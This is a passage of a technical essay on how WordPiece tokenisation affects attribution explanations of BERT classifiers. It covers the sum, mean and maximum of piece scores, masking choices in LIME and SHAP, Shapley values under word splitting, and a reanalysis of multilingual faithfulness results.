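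The sum also doesn't depend on how a word's contribution is divided among its pieces. If "ailments" is split into three pieces and contributes 0.30, the sum is 0.30 whether each piece scores 0.10 or one piece scores 0.30 and the others score zero. The mean is 0.10 in both cases, which makes the word look weaker than an unsplit word with the same contribution. The maximum is 0.10 in the first case and 0.30 in the second.

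But the sum can favour words just because they have many pieces. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 20 pieces, each piece gets 0.05, so a word with three pieces scores 0.15 and an unsplit word scores 0.05. The ranking then shows only how many pieces each word has, and rare or misspelt words rank highest.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose that piece scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, and compare a word of three pieces with an unsplit word:

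- By the sum, the split word ranks higher 96% of the time. The unsplit word wins only if its one score exceeds the total of the other three, which has a probability of 1/24.
- By the maximum, the split word ranks higher 75% of the time, because the highest of the four scores is equally likely to be any of them.
- By the mean or the first piece, each word ranks higher half the time.

Taking the maximum piece score gives split words an advantage, even though it uses only one score per word. The advantage will usually be smaller with real scores than with pure noise.

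The mean does remove it, but it lowers the score of a word whose evidence is in a single piece. Mohebbi and colleagues give an example of a piece with its own grammatical role. They trained simple classifiers on BERT's internal vectors to predict the tense of a sentence's main verb and whether its object was singular or plural. They then scored each piece with a version of gradient times input. The endings `##s` and `##ed` were among the highest-scoring pieces for tense, and `##s` was also among the highest for number. In the higher layers, the vectors for the plural `##s` and the verb ending `##s` formed separate groups. The first-piece rule would ignore the scores of these endings, because a piece with `##` is never the first in its word. The other rules would include the score of `##s` but wouldn't show that it came from the ending.

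A paper that reports mean scores can avoid most of the loss by also reporting the number of pieces per word, because the mean times the number of pieces gives the sum. The sum can't be recovered this way from maximum scores.

### From 768 numbers to one

The 768 products for each piece must be reduced to one score before the pieces can be combined. The formulas above add the products, but some papers use their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. The norm is never negative, so it measures the strength of an effect but not its direction. When these norms are summed over a word, pieces with opposite effects cannot cancel, and an extra piece cannot lower the total.

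The order of the steps also matters. *Inseq* (2023), which presents a toolkit for explaining text generation, describes merging the pieces `Expl` and `anation` into a word before reducing the word's many numbers to one. The order makes no difference if both steps are sums, but it can if the reduction uses a norm. For example, if two pieces have the vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 4), their norms are 3 and 5, so adding the norms gives 8. Adding the vectors first gives (0, 4), which has a norm of 4. If a paper says only "we used the L2 norm and summed over pieces", readers can't tell which order was used.

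### Attention between words

Converting attention between pieces into attention between words takes two rules, because a split word both receives and gives attention. Clark and colleagues needed both rules to compare BERT's attention heads with the grammar of sentences, which linguists annotate word by word. About 8% of the words in their data were split. They summed the attention weights to a split word's pieces and averaged the weights from them.

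Here is an invented example for "lossless audio", leaving out BERT's special symbols. Each row contains the weights from one piece:

| From | to `loss` | to `##less` | to `audio` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `loss` | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| `##less` | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| `audio` | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Adding the first two columns gives the attention to "lossless": 0.8 from `loss`, 0.6 from `##less` and 0.5 from `audio`. Averaging the first two rows then gives the attention from "lossless":

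| From | to "lossless" | to "audio" |
|---|---|---|
| "lossless" | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| "audio" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each row still adds up to 1. If we had also added the rows, the attention from "lossless" would add up to 2, because the weights from each of its two pieces add up to 1. If we had averaged the columns, the row for "audio" would add up to 0.75.

For each head and each word, Clark and colleagues then looked up which other word received the most attention. One head in layer 8 linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for always guessing the word two places to the left. Adding weights makes a split word more likely to receive the most attention, but so few words were split that this probably had little effect on the results.

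Explaining a classifier is simpler if we use only the attention from the classification symbol. That symbol is always a single piece, so the only rule we need is the one for attention to a word, which is to add up the attention to its pieces.

### Which rules do papers use?

Jain and colleagues used that rule. They took the attention from the classification symbol in the second-to-last layer, summed it over each word's pieces and averaged it over the heads. They then selected either the highest-scoring words or the fixed-length span of words with the highest total, and trained a second classifier on only the selected text. For single sentences from film reviews, which average 17 words, they selected 20% of the text, or about three words. A split word takes up one of these three places but brings the attention of all its pieces, so the sum probably favours it. This may affect which words the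 second classifier receives, but it doesn't make the explanation unfaithful to that classifier, which receives only the selected text.

Ghosh also added up the scores of a word's pieces, in a study of news bias that used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Ghosh says this preserves additivity. Ghosh then ranked words by the average size of their scores across all occurrences. For one of the two models, the top ten include "heartlessness" and "flippantly". Such words are probably several pieces long, so summing could partly explain their high ranks. Ghosh doesn't report the number of pieces, so readers can't check this.

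Scores can also cancel when they are averaged over a word's occurrences. A word that counts for a label in one text and against it in another can have an average near zero. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection, therefore uses the average signed score for direction and the average absolute score for size. Neither average can undo cancelling that happened earlier between the pieces of a word.

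In Mihaila's comparison of explanation methods with human marks, a word's score is the maximum of its pieces' scores. The procedure for choosing the top words excludes negative scores. According to the paper, working at the word level makes the evaluation independent of how different methods split words. All the methods explain the same BERT model, so the comparison between them may well be fair. But within each explanation, a split word has more chances to get a high score than an unsplit word. If people tend to mark rare content words, this could raise the agreement with human marks without the explanation being any better.

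Examples of averaging piece scores are harder to find for the input words of a classifier. Sharma and colleagues average output scores, which are not attributions. Their BERT model fills a gap in a text with one of five given words, and when an option consists of several pieces, they average the model's scores for those pieces. They also computed integrated gradients for the input and used offsets to group the pieces into words, but they don't say how they combined the scores. Averaging is more common for models that generate text. According to *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), earlier work on such models either left the scores at the level of pieces or combined them with simple rules such as the mean and the maximum.

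The first-piece rule can also apply to a model's output. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) describes attributions for a model's prediction of the next word in a story. If that word had several pieces, the researchers explained only the prediction of the first piece. For two of the models, the first piece was sometimes an empty string, so they used the second instead. A classifier outputs a label, so this problem doesn't arise.

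*Interpreto* (2025), a library for explaining language models, returns word scores by default because pieces can be hard to interpret. A user who keeps the default never chooses a rule for combining piece scores, and may not notice that the software has combined them.

### Is one rule better than the others?

No published experiment seems to compare the sum, mean, maximum and first-piece score while keeping a BERT classifier's piece scores fixed. Three of the studies above come close, but each compares something else.

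*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) compares two ways of reducing a vector's numbers to one score. It tests whether a multilingual model's attributions for an English sentence agree with those for its translations. To match "8pm" with the German "20 Uhr", the test adds the scores of "20" and "Uhr", so it already includes a sum. For gradient times input, the average correlation was 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the L2 norm. The mean here is the signed sum divided by 768, so the mean and the signed sum rank pieces the same way. For plain gradients, where the mean was taken over absolute values, the correlation was 0.57 with either method, so the sign probably accounts for most of the difference. The way a vector is reduced to one score can therefore matter a great deal, but these results don't establish how to combine pieces.

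*What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (2026) compares using the first piece with using the mean for Amharic and Hausa, but it applies these rules to the pieces' internal vectors rather than their attribution scores. A classifier then labels each word from the resulting vector. The paper's mathematical model predicts that the mean helps when each piece is an unbiased but noisy version of the word, and that it helps more when there are more pieces. If the first piece already represents the word well, the mean should do worse. The same could be true of attributions, and the best rule would then depend on the tokeniser.

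*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a test of whether explanations lose faithfulness when they use words instead of pieces. It compares these two levels but does not compare different rules for turning piece scores into word scores. Its models use BPE rather than WordPiece.

Without a direct comparison, the choice has to rest on what the scores mean. For integrated gradients and other additive methods, I would use the sum, because it is the only one of the five rules that keeps the total, and report the number of pieces next to each word. Gradient times input has no correct total to keep, so the argument for the sum is weaker there. In either case, computing the ranking under both the sum and the mean takes almost no extra work. If a word ranks first under only one of them, as "ailments" does, the claim that it decided the verdict depends on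 the rule.

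## How is a word removed when it is several pieces?

Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP score units of text by removing them, rerunning the classifier and comparing the outputs. Scoring "lossless" this way requires deciding whether to remove the whole word or its two pieces one at a time, and what to put in the gap.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out is the simplest of these methods:

1. Run the classifier on the full text and note its output for the predicted label, usually a probability.
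2. Remove one unit and run the classifier again.
3. Subtract the second output from the first. The difference is the unit's score.

A text of M units takes M + 1 runs. (Attackers use the same scores to choose which word to change.)

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if the text contains `loss` or `##less`, and 0 if it contains neither. Without `loss`, the text still has `##less`, so the output stays at 1 and `loss` scores 0. `##less` scores 0 for the same reason. Removing both pieces changes the output from 1 to 0, so the whole word scores 1. The sum and mean of the piece scores are both 0, so neither gives the word's score. If the classifier instead outputs 1 only when both pieces are present, each piece scores 1 and their sum is 2, although the output can only fall by 1.

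The overlap can be partial. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, a November 2026 audit of classifiers, gives the example of a patient's notes with two warning signs. Removing one sign lowers the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability p only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. Two pieces of one word could hide each other's effect in the same way.

### What goes in the gap?

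"The service focuses on lossless audio" has seven pieces, two of them from "lossless". The table shows five ways to remove that word. It leaves out BERT's special symbols at the start and end, and assumes that the substitute "digital" is a single piece.

| Replacement | Input to BERT | Pieces | Position of `audio` |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original text) | the service focuses on loss ##less audio | 7 | 7 |
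| Nothing; tokenise again | the service focuses on audio | 5 | 5 |
| One [MASK] | the service focuses on [MASK] audio | 6 | 6 |
| One [MASK] per piece | the service focuses on [MASK] [MASK] audio | 7 | 7 |
| [UNK] | the service focuses on [UNK] audio | 6 | 6 |
| A likely substitute | the service focuses on digital audio | 6 | 6 |

Deletion shortens the text and moves everything after the deleted word to earlier positions. BERT adds a vector for each position, so the input vector for `audio` changes even though the word is still there. But the input contains only ordinary pieces, and in this case it still reads well, whereas deleting "focuses" would leave a sentence without a verb. The other words keep their pieces because WordPiece splits each pre-token separately.

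Deleting a single piece can create a new word. Without `loss`, the text reads "the service focuses on less audio", and the tokeniser produces `less`, which has a different vector from `##less`. The score for `loss` then measures the effect of replacing "lossless" with "less". If a program deletes `loss` from the list of pieces and doesn't tokenise again, `##less` comes directly after `on`, so the two pieces spell "onless".

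Replacing each piece of the word with its own [MASK] keeps every other piece in its position. But the number of masks still reveals how many pieces the word had, and having several suggests that it was rare or misspelt. Replacing the whole word with a single [MASK] hides this number but moves the later pieces t − 1 positions earlier, for a word of t pieces.

[UNK] changes the input's length as much as a single [MASK] does, but BERT has been trained on it in ordinary text, where it mostly stands for characters such as emoji. If emoji were common in the positive examples during fine-tuning, the classifier may treat [UNK] as evidence for "positive".

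Replacing the word with likely substitutes gives the most natural inputs. A program can use a language model to generate several words that fit the gap, run the classifier on each version and average the outputs. This takes more runs, and someone has to decide how many pieces a substitute may have. The score for "lossless" now measures how much it matters that the text has this word rather than "digital" or "live". A word whose likely substitutes are all near-synonyms will therefore score close to 0, even if the classification depends on it.

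Explanation software often sets a default for this choice. The text sampler in ELI5, an open-source library, deletes words by default. To keep the number of words constant, its documentation suggests a filler such as "UNKN", but BERT's tokeniser would treat that string as ordinary text and probably split it into several pieces. The text masker in the SHAP library works on the tokeniser's pieces and uses the tokeniser's own mask symbol by default. One of its settings replaces a run of masks with a single mask. This setting ignores word boundaries, so when it is on, removing "lossless" and removing "lossless audio" both leave one [MASK].

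ferret, a library that runs several explanation methods, applies LIME to pieces and puts in one [MASK] for each. A comment in its code warns that masking and removing give different results and describes a setting for choosing between them, but the code for removing is missing. The program also turns the masked pieces back into text and tokenises that text again. With BERT, masking `loss` should therefore produce "[MASK]less", which becomes [MASK] and `less`, so the score for `loss` includes the effect of changing its neighbour.

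### Whole-word masking

Pre-training determines which patterns of masks BERT has seen. The original procedure picked pieces at random, so when it picked one piece of a two-piece word, it also picked the other only about 15% of the time. For a three-piece word, it picked both of the others about 2% of the time. The model therefore mostly learned to fill gaps in split words using the remaining pieces, and rarely had to predict a long word with all its pieces missing.

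Whole-word masking reverses this, because it always picks all the pieces of a word together. When Google trained models this way, one [MASK] per piece was the usual way to hide a word, and hiding only `loss` was unusual. Neither kind of model was trained with a single [MASK] in place of two pieces. A single [MASK] is normal input for both, but their training leads them to predict a one-piece word there.

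The case for using one [MASK] per piece is good for models pre-trained with whole-word masking and weaker for the original models. Masking has two problems with either kind of model. Fine-tuning normally uses labelled texts without masks, so the classifier has not been trained to label masked text. Pre-training also replaced only about 12% of the pieces with [MASK] (80% of the 15% selected), while LIME typically removes about half of the text.

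### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, removes many units at once and fits a simple formula to the results:

1. Represent the text as a list of ones, one for each distinct word. A 0 means that the word is absent.
2. Make many altered copies. For each copy, draw a random number of words to keep, then draw that many words at random.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
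4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the cosine distance between its list and the original's, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Choose K words with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Then fit a weighted linear regression to those K words. Its coefficients are the word scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately separated the units of the explanation from the features the model uses. LIME can therefore remove whole words from the text before the tokeniser splits it into pieces. Running LIME on pieces, as ferret does, changes steps 2 and 4.

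If every number of kept units from none to all is equally likely in step 2, a word of t pieces is completely absent from 1/(t + 1) of the copies and completely present in another 1/(t + 1). A one-piece word is therefore present in half the copies and absent from the rest. A three-piece word is completely present in a quarter and completely absent from a quarter. The other half contain only fragments of it, so half the copies LIME uses to estimate the word's effect are texts that nobody would write.

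When the units are pieces, step 4 also gives less weight to the most useful copy, the one that lacks only the word in question. For example, a text might have six different words, one split into three pieces and the others left whole, which makes eight different pieces. The copy without the split word is at a distance of 1 − √(5/6) ≈ 0.09 if the units are words, but 1 − √(5/8) ≈ 0.21 if they are pieces.

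Removing whole words at random also produces unusual texts. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and removed either a random sentence or the same number of random words. They measured how far BERT's vectors at the classification symbol moved as a group, using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one set of points into another. The distance from the original texts was 8.6 after removing words and 4.1 after removing sentences. In a second test, they removed only five words and trained a program to distinguish altered from unaltered texts by their vectors. The program did much better with missing words than with a missing sentence, for which it often did little better than guessing.

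Rychener and colleagues recommend explaining classifiers by whole sentences. With 10 altered copies per text, their method scored 89% on a measure of how well it found the important sentence. LIME scored 38% with 10 copies and 58% with 100. The benchmark favours their method, since the right answer is always a sentence and LIME's word scores had to be added up for the comparison. The measurements of distance don't have this problem, but they only cover deletion, so we can't tell from them whether masks would have moved the vectors more or less.

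### Shapley values

SHAP takes its scores from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the units of the text and the payoff is the model's output. Add the units one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. A unit's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If N is the set of all n units and v(S) is the output when only the units in S are present, the value of unit i is

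φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of units that doesn't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S arrive before i.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if `loss`, `##less` and `audio` are all present, and 0 otherwise. When the pieces are added one at a time, the last one changes the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Each piece comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the two pieces of "lossless" total 2/3. If the units are words instead, "lossless" and "audio" get 1/2 each. The classifier and the text are the same in both cases, so "lossless" gets a larger share when the units are pieces only because WordPiece split it.

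Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, analyse the same game for sellers of training data. A seller who splits one dataset between two accounts can raise their share of the payment from 1/2 to 2/3. Their general formula also applies to words. If the output needs all of n words and one word has t pieces, that word's share rises from 1/n to t/(n + t − 1). With two words, a three-piece word gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, and with ten words, a two-piece word gets 0.18 instead of 0.10.

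Splitting doesn't always raise a word's share. The table adds two other classifiers to the example and compares Shapley values with leave-one-out for "lossless":

| The output is 1 if the text contains | Leave-one-out, pieces added up | Leave-one-out, whole word | Shapley, pieces added up | Shapley, whole word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| c and at least one of a and b | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
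| at least one of a and b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, either piece can replace the other, so each is rarely decisive, and splitting lowers the word's share to 1/3. In the third row, the Shapley value gives the right total where leave-one-out gives 0. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) gives a condition on the payoff under which splitting a group raises its total. Splitting makes no difference if the output is a sum of separate contributions, one per word, and the words are statistically independent. This follows from a step in a proof in *groupShapley* (2021), which shows that the effect of adding a piece then depends only on the other pieces of its own word. BERT mixes information between words in every layer, so there is little reason to expect its output to be such a sum.

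Adding up SHAP values within each word, as Ghosh does, keeps the total over the text correct but can't remove the difference, since "lossless" would still get 2/3 in the first row. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only scores of their type with three desirable properties: they add up to the output, they are zero for absent units, and a unit's score never falls when the model changes so that the unit contributes more. But the theorem applies only after someone has chosen the units and decided what absence means, so the correct scores for pieces differ from those for words.

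Burnat and Davidson's solution is to group everything that belongs to one owner before computing the values. This is hard in a data market, where sellers can hide their accounts, but easy in a text, where character offsets show which pieces belong to which word. A program can therefore remove and restore a word's pieces together.

The SHAP library's Partition explainer partly solves this problem. It arranges the units in a tree and, according to SHAP's documentation, gives a group of correlated units the credit it would have had as a single unit. If the tree joins a and b first, they get 1/4 each and c gets 1/2, so the word's total is correct. If it joins b and c first, a gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each, so "lossless" gets 3/4, more than it would without a tree. By default, the explainer takes the tree from the text masker's own grouping of the pieces. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative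 Sentiment Classification*, a tutorial that uses this explainer, describes the result as "word-level importance", although the masker's units are the tokeniser's pieces.

### Kernel SHAP and the meaning of "absent"

An exact Shapley value needs the output for every subset of units, or 2ᴹ runs for M units. Each extra piece therefore doubles the work. Kernel SHAP reduces it by fitting a linear formula to a sample of subsets, as LIME does, but it gives a copy that keeps m of the M units the weight

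(M − 1) / [C(M, m) × m × (M − m)]

where C(M, m) is the number of ways to choose m units out of M. The weight is infinite when m is 0 or M, which forces the formula to match the output for the empty and the full text exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with all subsets included, the coefficients are the Shapley values. In the first example, all six partial texts have an output of 0 and the same weight, and the coefficients have to add up to 1, so the regression also gives 1/3 each.

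*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this result depends on the outputs that go into the regression, and therefore on what the model receives when a unit is absent. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, the output for a partial text is the average output over everything that could fill the gaps, given the units that remain. Filling the gaps with likely substitutes comes closest to this definition. Deletion and [MASK] are stand-ins that need less computation, and SHAP's text masker uses one version of each masked text, with no averaging.

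### Deletion compared with [MASK]

The November 2026 audit compared the two on Tev1-0.8B, a small classifier built on the language model Qwen3.5. One task was e-SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The audit removed whole words and measured comprehensiveness, which is the average fall in the predicted label's probability after removing the highest-scoring units. It averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. These are the results for e-SNLI:

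| Ranking of words | Deletion | [MASK] |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 0.598 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| Kernel SHAP on probabilities | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.526 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.297 |

Every method did worse with [MASK]. The random ranking should pick mostly unimportant words, so the fall in probability it causes largely reflects the damage that removal itself does. That damage was greater with [MASK], so the best method's lead over random shrank from 0.469 to 0.301, a much bigger change than the one from 0.664 to 0.598.

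These figures are weak evidence of which option is better for BERT. Tev1 predicts text from left to right and was not trained with [MASK]. The symbol appeared throughout BERT's pre-training, so the gap could well be smaller or reversed. The audit also repeated its tests with pieces as the units, and comprehensiveness stayed within 0.03 of the results for words. But those pieces came from BPE, not WordPiece, and each test removed a percentage of the units, so the two versions didn't remove the same amount of text.

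Replacing words with [MASK] can also be a problem in BERT classifiers. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied a BERT model that detects dementia by filling in a [MASK] at the end of the sentence "Patient has diagnosis". When they masked the words with the highest scores, the predicted probability of dementia fell only slightly or even rose. They conclude that the scores are not faithful. That is plausible, but a model that gives its answer at a [MASK] might also react oddly to additional masks.

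### Do smaller units need more runs?

A text has at least as many pieces as words, so explaining a prediction by pieces can require more information from the same number of runs. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) argue in *The Query Channel* that this can make an explanation impossible to recover. They treat each run of the classifier as a noisy message about which units matter. If k out of d units matter, there are C(d, k) possible answers, and identifying the right one takes log₂ C(d, k) bits, but each run supplies only a limited number.

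For example, if 2 words out of 20 matter, there are 190 possible pairs, so identifying the right one takes 7.6 bits. If the same text has 30 pieces, and the two important words have two pieces each, there are 27,405 ways to choose four pieces, so the explanation takes 14.7 bits, almost twice as much. This increase occurs only if the program treats every piece as a separate candidate. If it groups the pieces into words, there are still only 190 possible pairs, however finely WordPiece cuts the text.

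Karakaya and Ercetin prove that if an explanation needs more bits per run than a run can supply, the chance of finding exactly the right units goes to zero as the problem grows, whatever method one uses. They also prove that below this limit, an exhaustive search almost always succeeds with enough runs, provided the output is a weighted sum of the units present plus random noise. Both proofs are about an idealised classifier whose noise is independent from run to run. A fine-tuned BERT normally gives the same output every time for the same input, so most of the "noise" would be its non-random departure from the weighted sum.

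Their experiments used artificial data and a photograph of an astronaut. With 300 runs, the method could locate the face when it divided the photograph into a few large segments, but it failed as the number of segments approached 300. For text, they only suggest that very fine tokenisation "may" have the same effect on TokenSHAP, a Shapley method for language models, and they leave the test to future work. Applying this result to text also assumes that a run supplies about as much information about pieces as about words. If the classifier treats `loss` on its own quite differently from "lossless", the runs that separate the pieces may be noisier, and the limit would then be stricter than the number of pieces suggests.

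## Does splitting words make explanations worse?

Karakaya and Ercetin give one theoretical reason to expect worse explanations when a tokeniser splits words into many pieces. The largest experiment on the question found less faithful explanations for a multilingual model that splits many words. But it found the opposite for multilingual BERT and provides only limited evidence that tokenisation is the cause.

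### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two usual measures of faithfulness come from *ERASER*. DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-scoring part of a text x, called the rationale r. They then compare the probability m that the model gives its predicted label j for the full text, for the text without the rationale, and for the rationale alone:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

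Suppose the predicted class has a probability of 0.95 on the full text, 0.65 without the rationale and 0.90 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the text the model used should lower the probability, and low sufficiency, because that text alone should keep the probability about the same.

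Both numbers depend on the length of the rationale, so *ERASER* averages them over five lengths, from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens. It also reports them for random scores, a baseline that can be surprisingly strong. For a BERT-based classifier on e-SNLI, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.437, compared with 0.081 for random scores. But attention had a sufficiency of 0.583, compared with 0.487 for random scores, so random tokens preserved the prediction better than the tokens with the most attention.

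If the tokens are pieces, "the top 10%" covers different amounts of text under different tokenisers. Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, mention two Spanish words that Spanish BERT keeps whole. Multilingual BERT splits "desagradable" ("unpleasant") into `desa`, `##grada` and `##ble`, and "defectos" ("defects") into `def`, `##ecto` and `##s`. Suppose a 20-word review contains both, and both tokenisers keep every other word whole. Spanish BERT's input has 20 pieces, so the top 10% is two pieces, enough to remove both words. Multilingual BERT's input has 24 pieces, so the top 10%, rounded down, is also two pieces, too few to remove all of either word. Comprehensiveness could therefore be lower for multilingual BERT even if both models relied on the same two words.

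The earlier formula for copying human marks to pieces can also convert a share of pieces into a share of words. At 1.319 pieces per word, a rationale containing 10% of the pieces covers 13.2% of the words if those words are all unsplit, but 6.6% if each is split in two. Splitting words into more pieces can therefore make the rationale cover either more or less of the text.

Splitting also affects the random scores. Removing a random 10% of the pieces removes an unsplit word 10% of the time, but at least one piece of a three-piece word 27% of the time. Random removal therefore damages more words when the tokeniser splits words into more pieces, which could make a real explanation look worse by comparison.

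### Multilingual and monolingual models

A multilingual model shares its vocabulary among many languages, so it tends to split more words than a model trained on one language. In each of English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi, Zhao and Aletras compared a monolingual BERT with multilingual BERT, and a monolingual RoBERTa with XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. Multilingual BERT uses WordPiece, while XLM-R uses the SentencePiece tokeniser.

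They fine-tuned the models on three tasks per language, 15 in all, including sentiment analysis, topic classification and paraphrase detection. They then scored the pieces with five methods:

- attention from the classification symbol in the last layer
- the same attention multiplied by its gradient
- gradient times input
- integrated gradients
- DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a blank input.

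They normalised both measures by how far the probability falls when the model receives a blank input, written 0 here:

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(x) − p(x \ r)] / [p(x) − p(0)]

normalised sufficiency = 1 − [p(x) − p(r)] / [p(x) − p(0)]

Negative differences count as zero. If the blank input gives 0.50 in the earlier example, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67 and normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.05 / 0.45 = 0.89. Higher is now better for both. Zhao and Aletras averaged each measure over the top 10%, 20% and 50% of pieces, with smaller shares for long texts. They then divided each average by the result for random scores, so a score of 1 means an explanation is no better than random.

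The table shows their results for the four languages that put spaces between words. The last column is the multilingual model's comprehensiveness minus the monolingual model's, averaged over tasks and methods.

| Language | Models | Monolingual fertility | Multilingual fertility | Comprehensiveness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | BERT, multilingual BERT | 1.115 | 1.179 | +0.079 |
| Spanish | BERT, multilingual BERT | 1.283 | 1.369 | +0.168 |
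| French | BERT, multilingual BERT | 1.456 | 1.461 | +0.202 |
| Hindi | BERT, multilingual BERT | 1.549 | 1.908 | −0.080 |
| English | RoBERTa, XLM-R | 1.125 | 1.319 | −0.378 |
| Spanish | RoBERTa, XLM-R | 1.290 | 1.409 | −0.121 |
| French | RoBERTa, XLM-R | 1.345 | 1.531 | −0.455 |
| Hindi | RoBERTa, XLM-R | 3.673 | 1.524 | −0.018 |

XLM-R splits 26.1% of English words, while RoBERTa splits only 7.6%. XLM-R's explanations were clearly less faithful in English, Spanish and French. But multilingual BERT also splits words in these languages more finely than the monolingual BERT models do, and its explanations were more faithful. The differences in Chinese have the same signs, +0.129 for multilingual BERT and −0.157 for XLM-R.

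Zhao and Aletras suggest that splitting words makes explanations worse only when the fertility gap is larger than about 0.1, as it is for XLM-R in English, Spanish and French. Across these three languages and both pairs of models, the fertility gap correlated at −0.91 with the comprehensiveness gap and −0.86 with the sufficiency gap.

### How strong is the correlation?

The paper contains some errors here, but they don't affect the result much. In the table behind the correlation, the labels "BERT" and "RoBERTa" are swapped, as the fertility figures for individual datasets show. The faithfulness figures for XLM-R come from its large version, although the text says they come from the smaller one. With the smaller model's figures, the correlation is −0.94. The data and the paper's appendix also show that multilingual explanations become less faithful when the fertility gap exceeds 0.1, but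 one sentence in the main text says they become more faithful.

A bigger problem is that the correlation rests on six points in two clusters. The three points for multilingual BERT have small fertility gaps and positive comprehensiveness gaps, while the three for XLM-R have large fertility gaps and negative comprehensiveness gaps. Any other difference between the two pairs of models, such as their training data, could produce the same pattern.

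The appendix lists results for each of the nine datasets in these languages, so we can check the relationship within each pair of models. Across datasets, the correlation between the fertility gap and the comprehensiveness gap is +0.36 for multilingual and monolingual BERT, and −0.08 for XLM-R and RoBERTa. Nine points are too few to establish much, but there is no sign of a strong negative relationship in either pair. On French product reviews, for example, the fertility gap was 0.14, and comprehensiveness was 2.07 for RoBERTa and 1.03 for XLM-R. On a French paraphrase task, the fertility gap was larger, at 0.22, but the scores were much closer, at 1.18 and 1.11.

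Zhao and Aletras left Hindi out of the correlation because the models' explanations differed little in faithfulness. But Hindi is a good test of whether splitting words makes explanations less faithful, because the Hindi RoBERTa's tokeniser splits 87% of words and XLM-R's splits only 33%. If splitting did much harm, XLM-R should have a large advantage in Hindi, and it has none. Adding both Hindi pairs changes the correlation from −0.91 to −0.14. The Hindi RoBERTa's extreme fertility strongly influences the new figure, so it is no better an estimate, but the change shows how much the original result depends on which languages are included.

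### Model size and "soft" measures

Zhao and Aletras also consider model size. XLM-R has 278 million parameters and the English RoBERTa has 125 million. Most of the difference is in the vocabulary. XLM-R's embedding table has 250,000 pieces with 768 numbers each, or 192 million parameters, and RoBERTa's has about 38 million. This leaves around 86 million for the rest of each model, so we can't learn much about the effect of larger layers by comparing them.

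The large version of XLM-R is a better test because it has 24 layers instead of 12. The average sufficiency gap with RoBERTa grew from −0.100 to −0.186, but the comprehensiveness gap shrank slightly, from −0.226 to −0.197. In English, BERT-large scored lower than the smaller BERT in 13 of 16 comparisons. So size probably matters too, at least for some measures.

The gaps disappear with "soft" versions of the measures, which disturb every piece in proportion to its score instead of removing a fixed share of pieces. French soft comprehensiveness was 1.095 for RoBERTa and 1.099 for XLM-R. Removing fixed shares may have caused the original gaps. But soft comprehensiveness was about 1.20 in English and 1.10 in French for almost every model, task and method, so it may be unable to detect differences in faithfulness.

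Other evidence also suggests that the fixed share matters. The average sufficiency gap between multilingual BERT and monolingual BERT was 0.106 for the top 10% of pieces but only 0.030 for the top 50%. Splitting could therefore be affecting short rationales, although here the model that splits words more finely had the higher scores.

### Giving XLM-R a French tokeniser

The best evidence that tokenisation matters comes from changing a model's tokeniser. Zhao and Aletras replaced XLM-R's tokeniser with the French RoBERTa's. Pieces in both vocabularies kept their XLM-R vectors, and each new piece received a weighted average of the vectors of similar shared pieces. They also tested an English RoBERTa that other researchers had adapted to French in a similar way. These are the comprehensiveness scores on the French tasks:

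| Model | Tokeniser | Integrated gradients | Average of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | French | 1.667 | 1.510 |
| English RoBERTa, adapted | French | 1.474 | 1.345 |
| XLM-R, adapted | French | 1.435 | 1.370 |
| XLM-R | its own | 1.069 | 1.055 |

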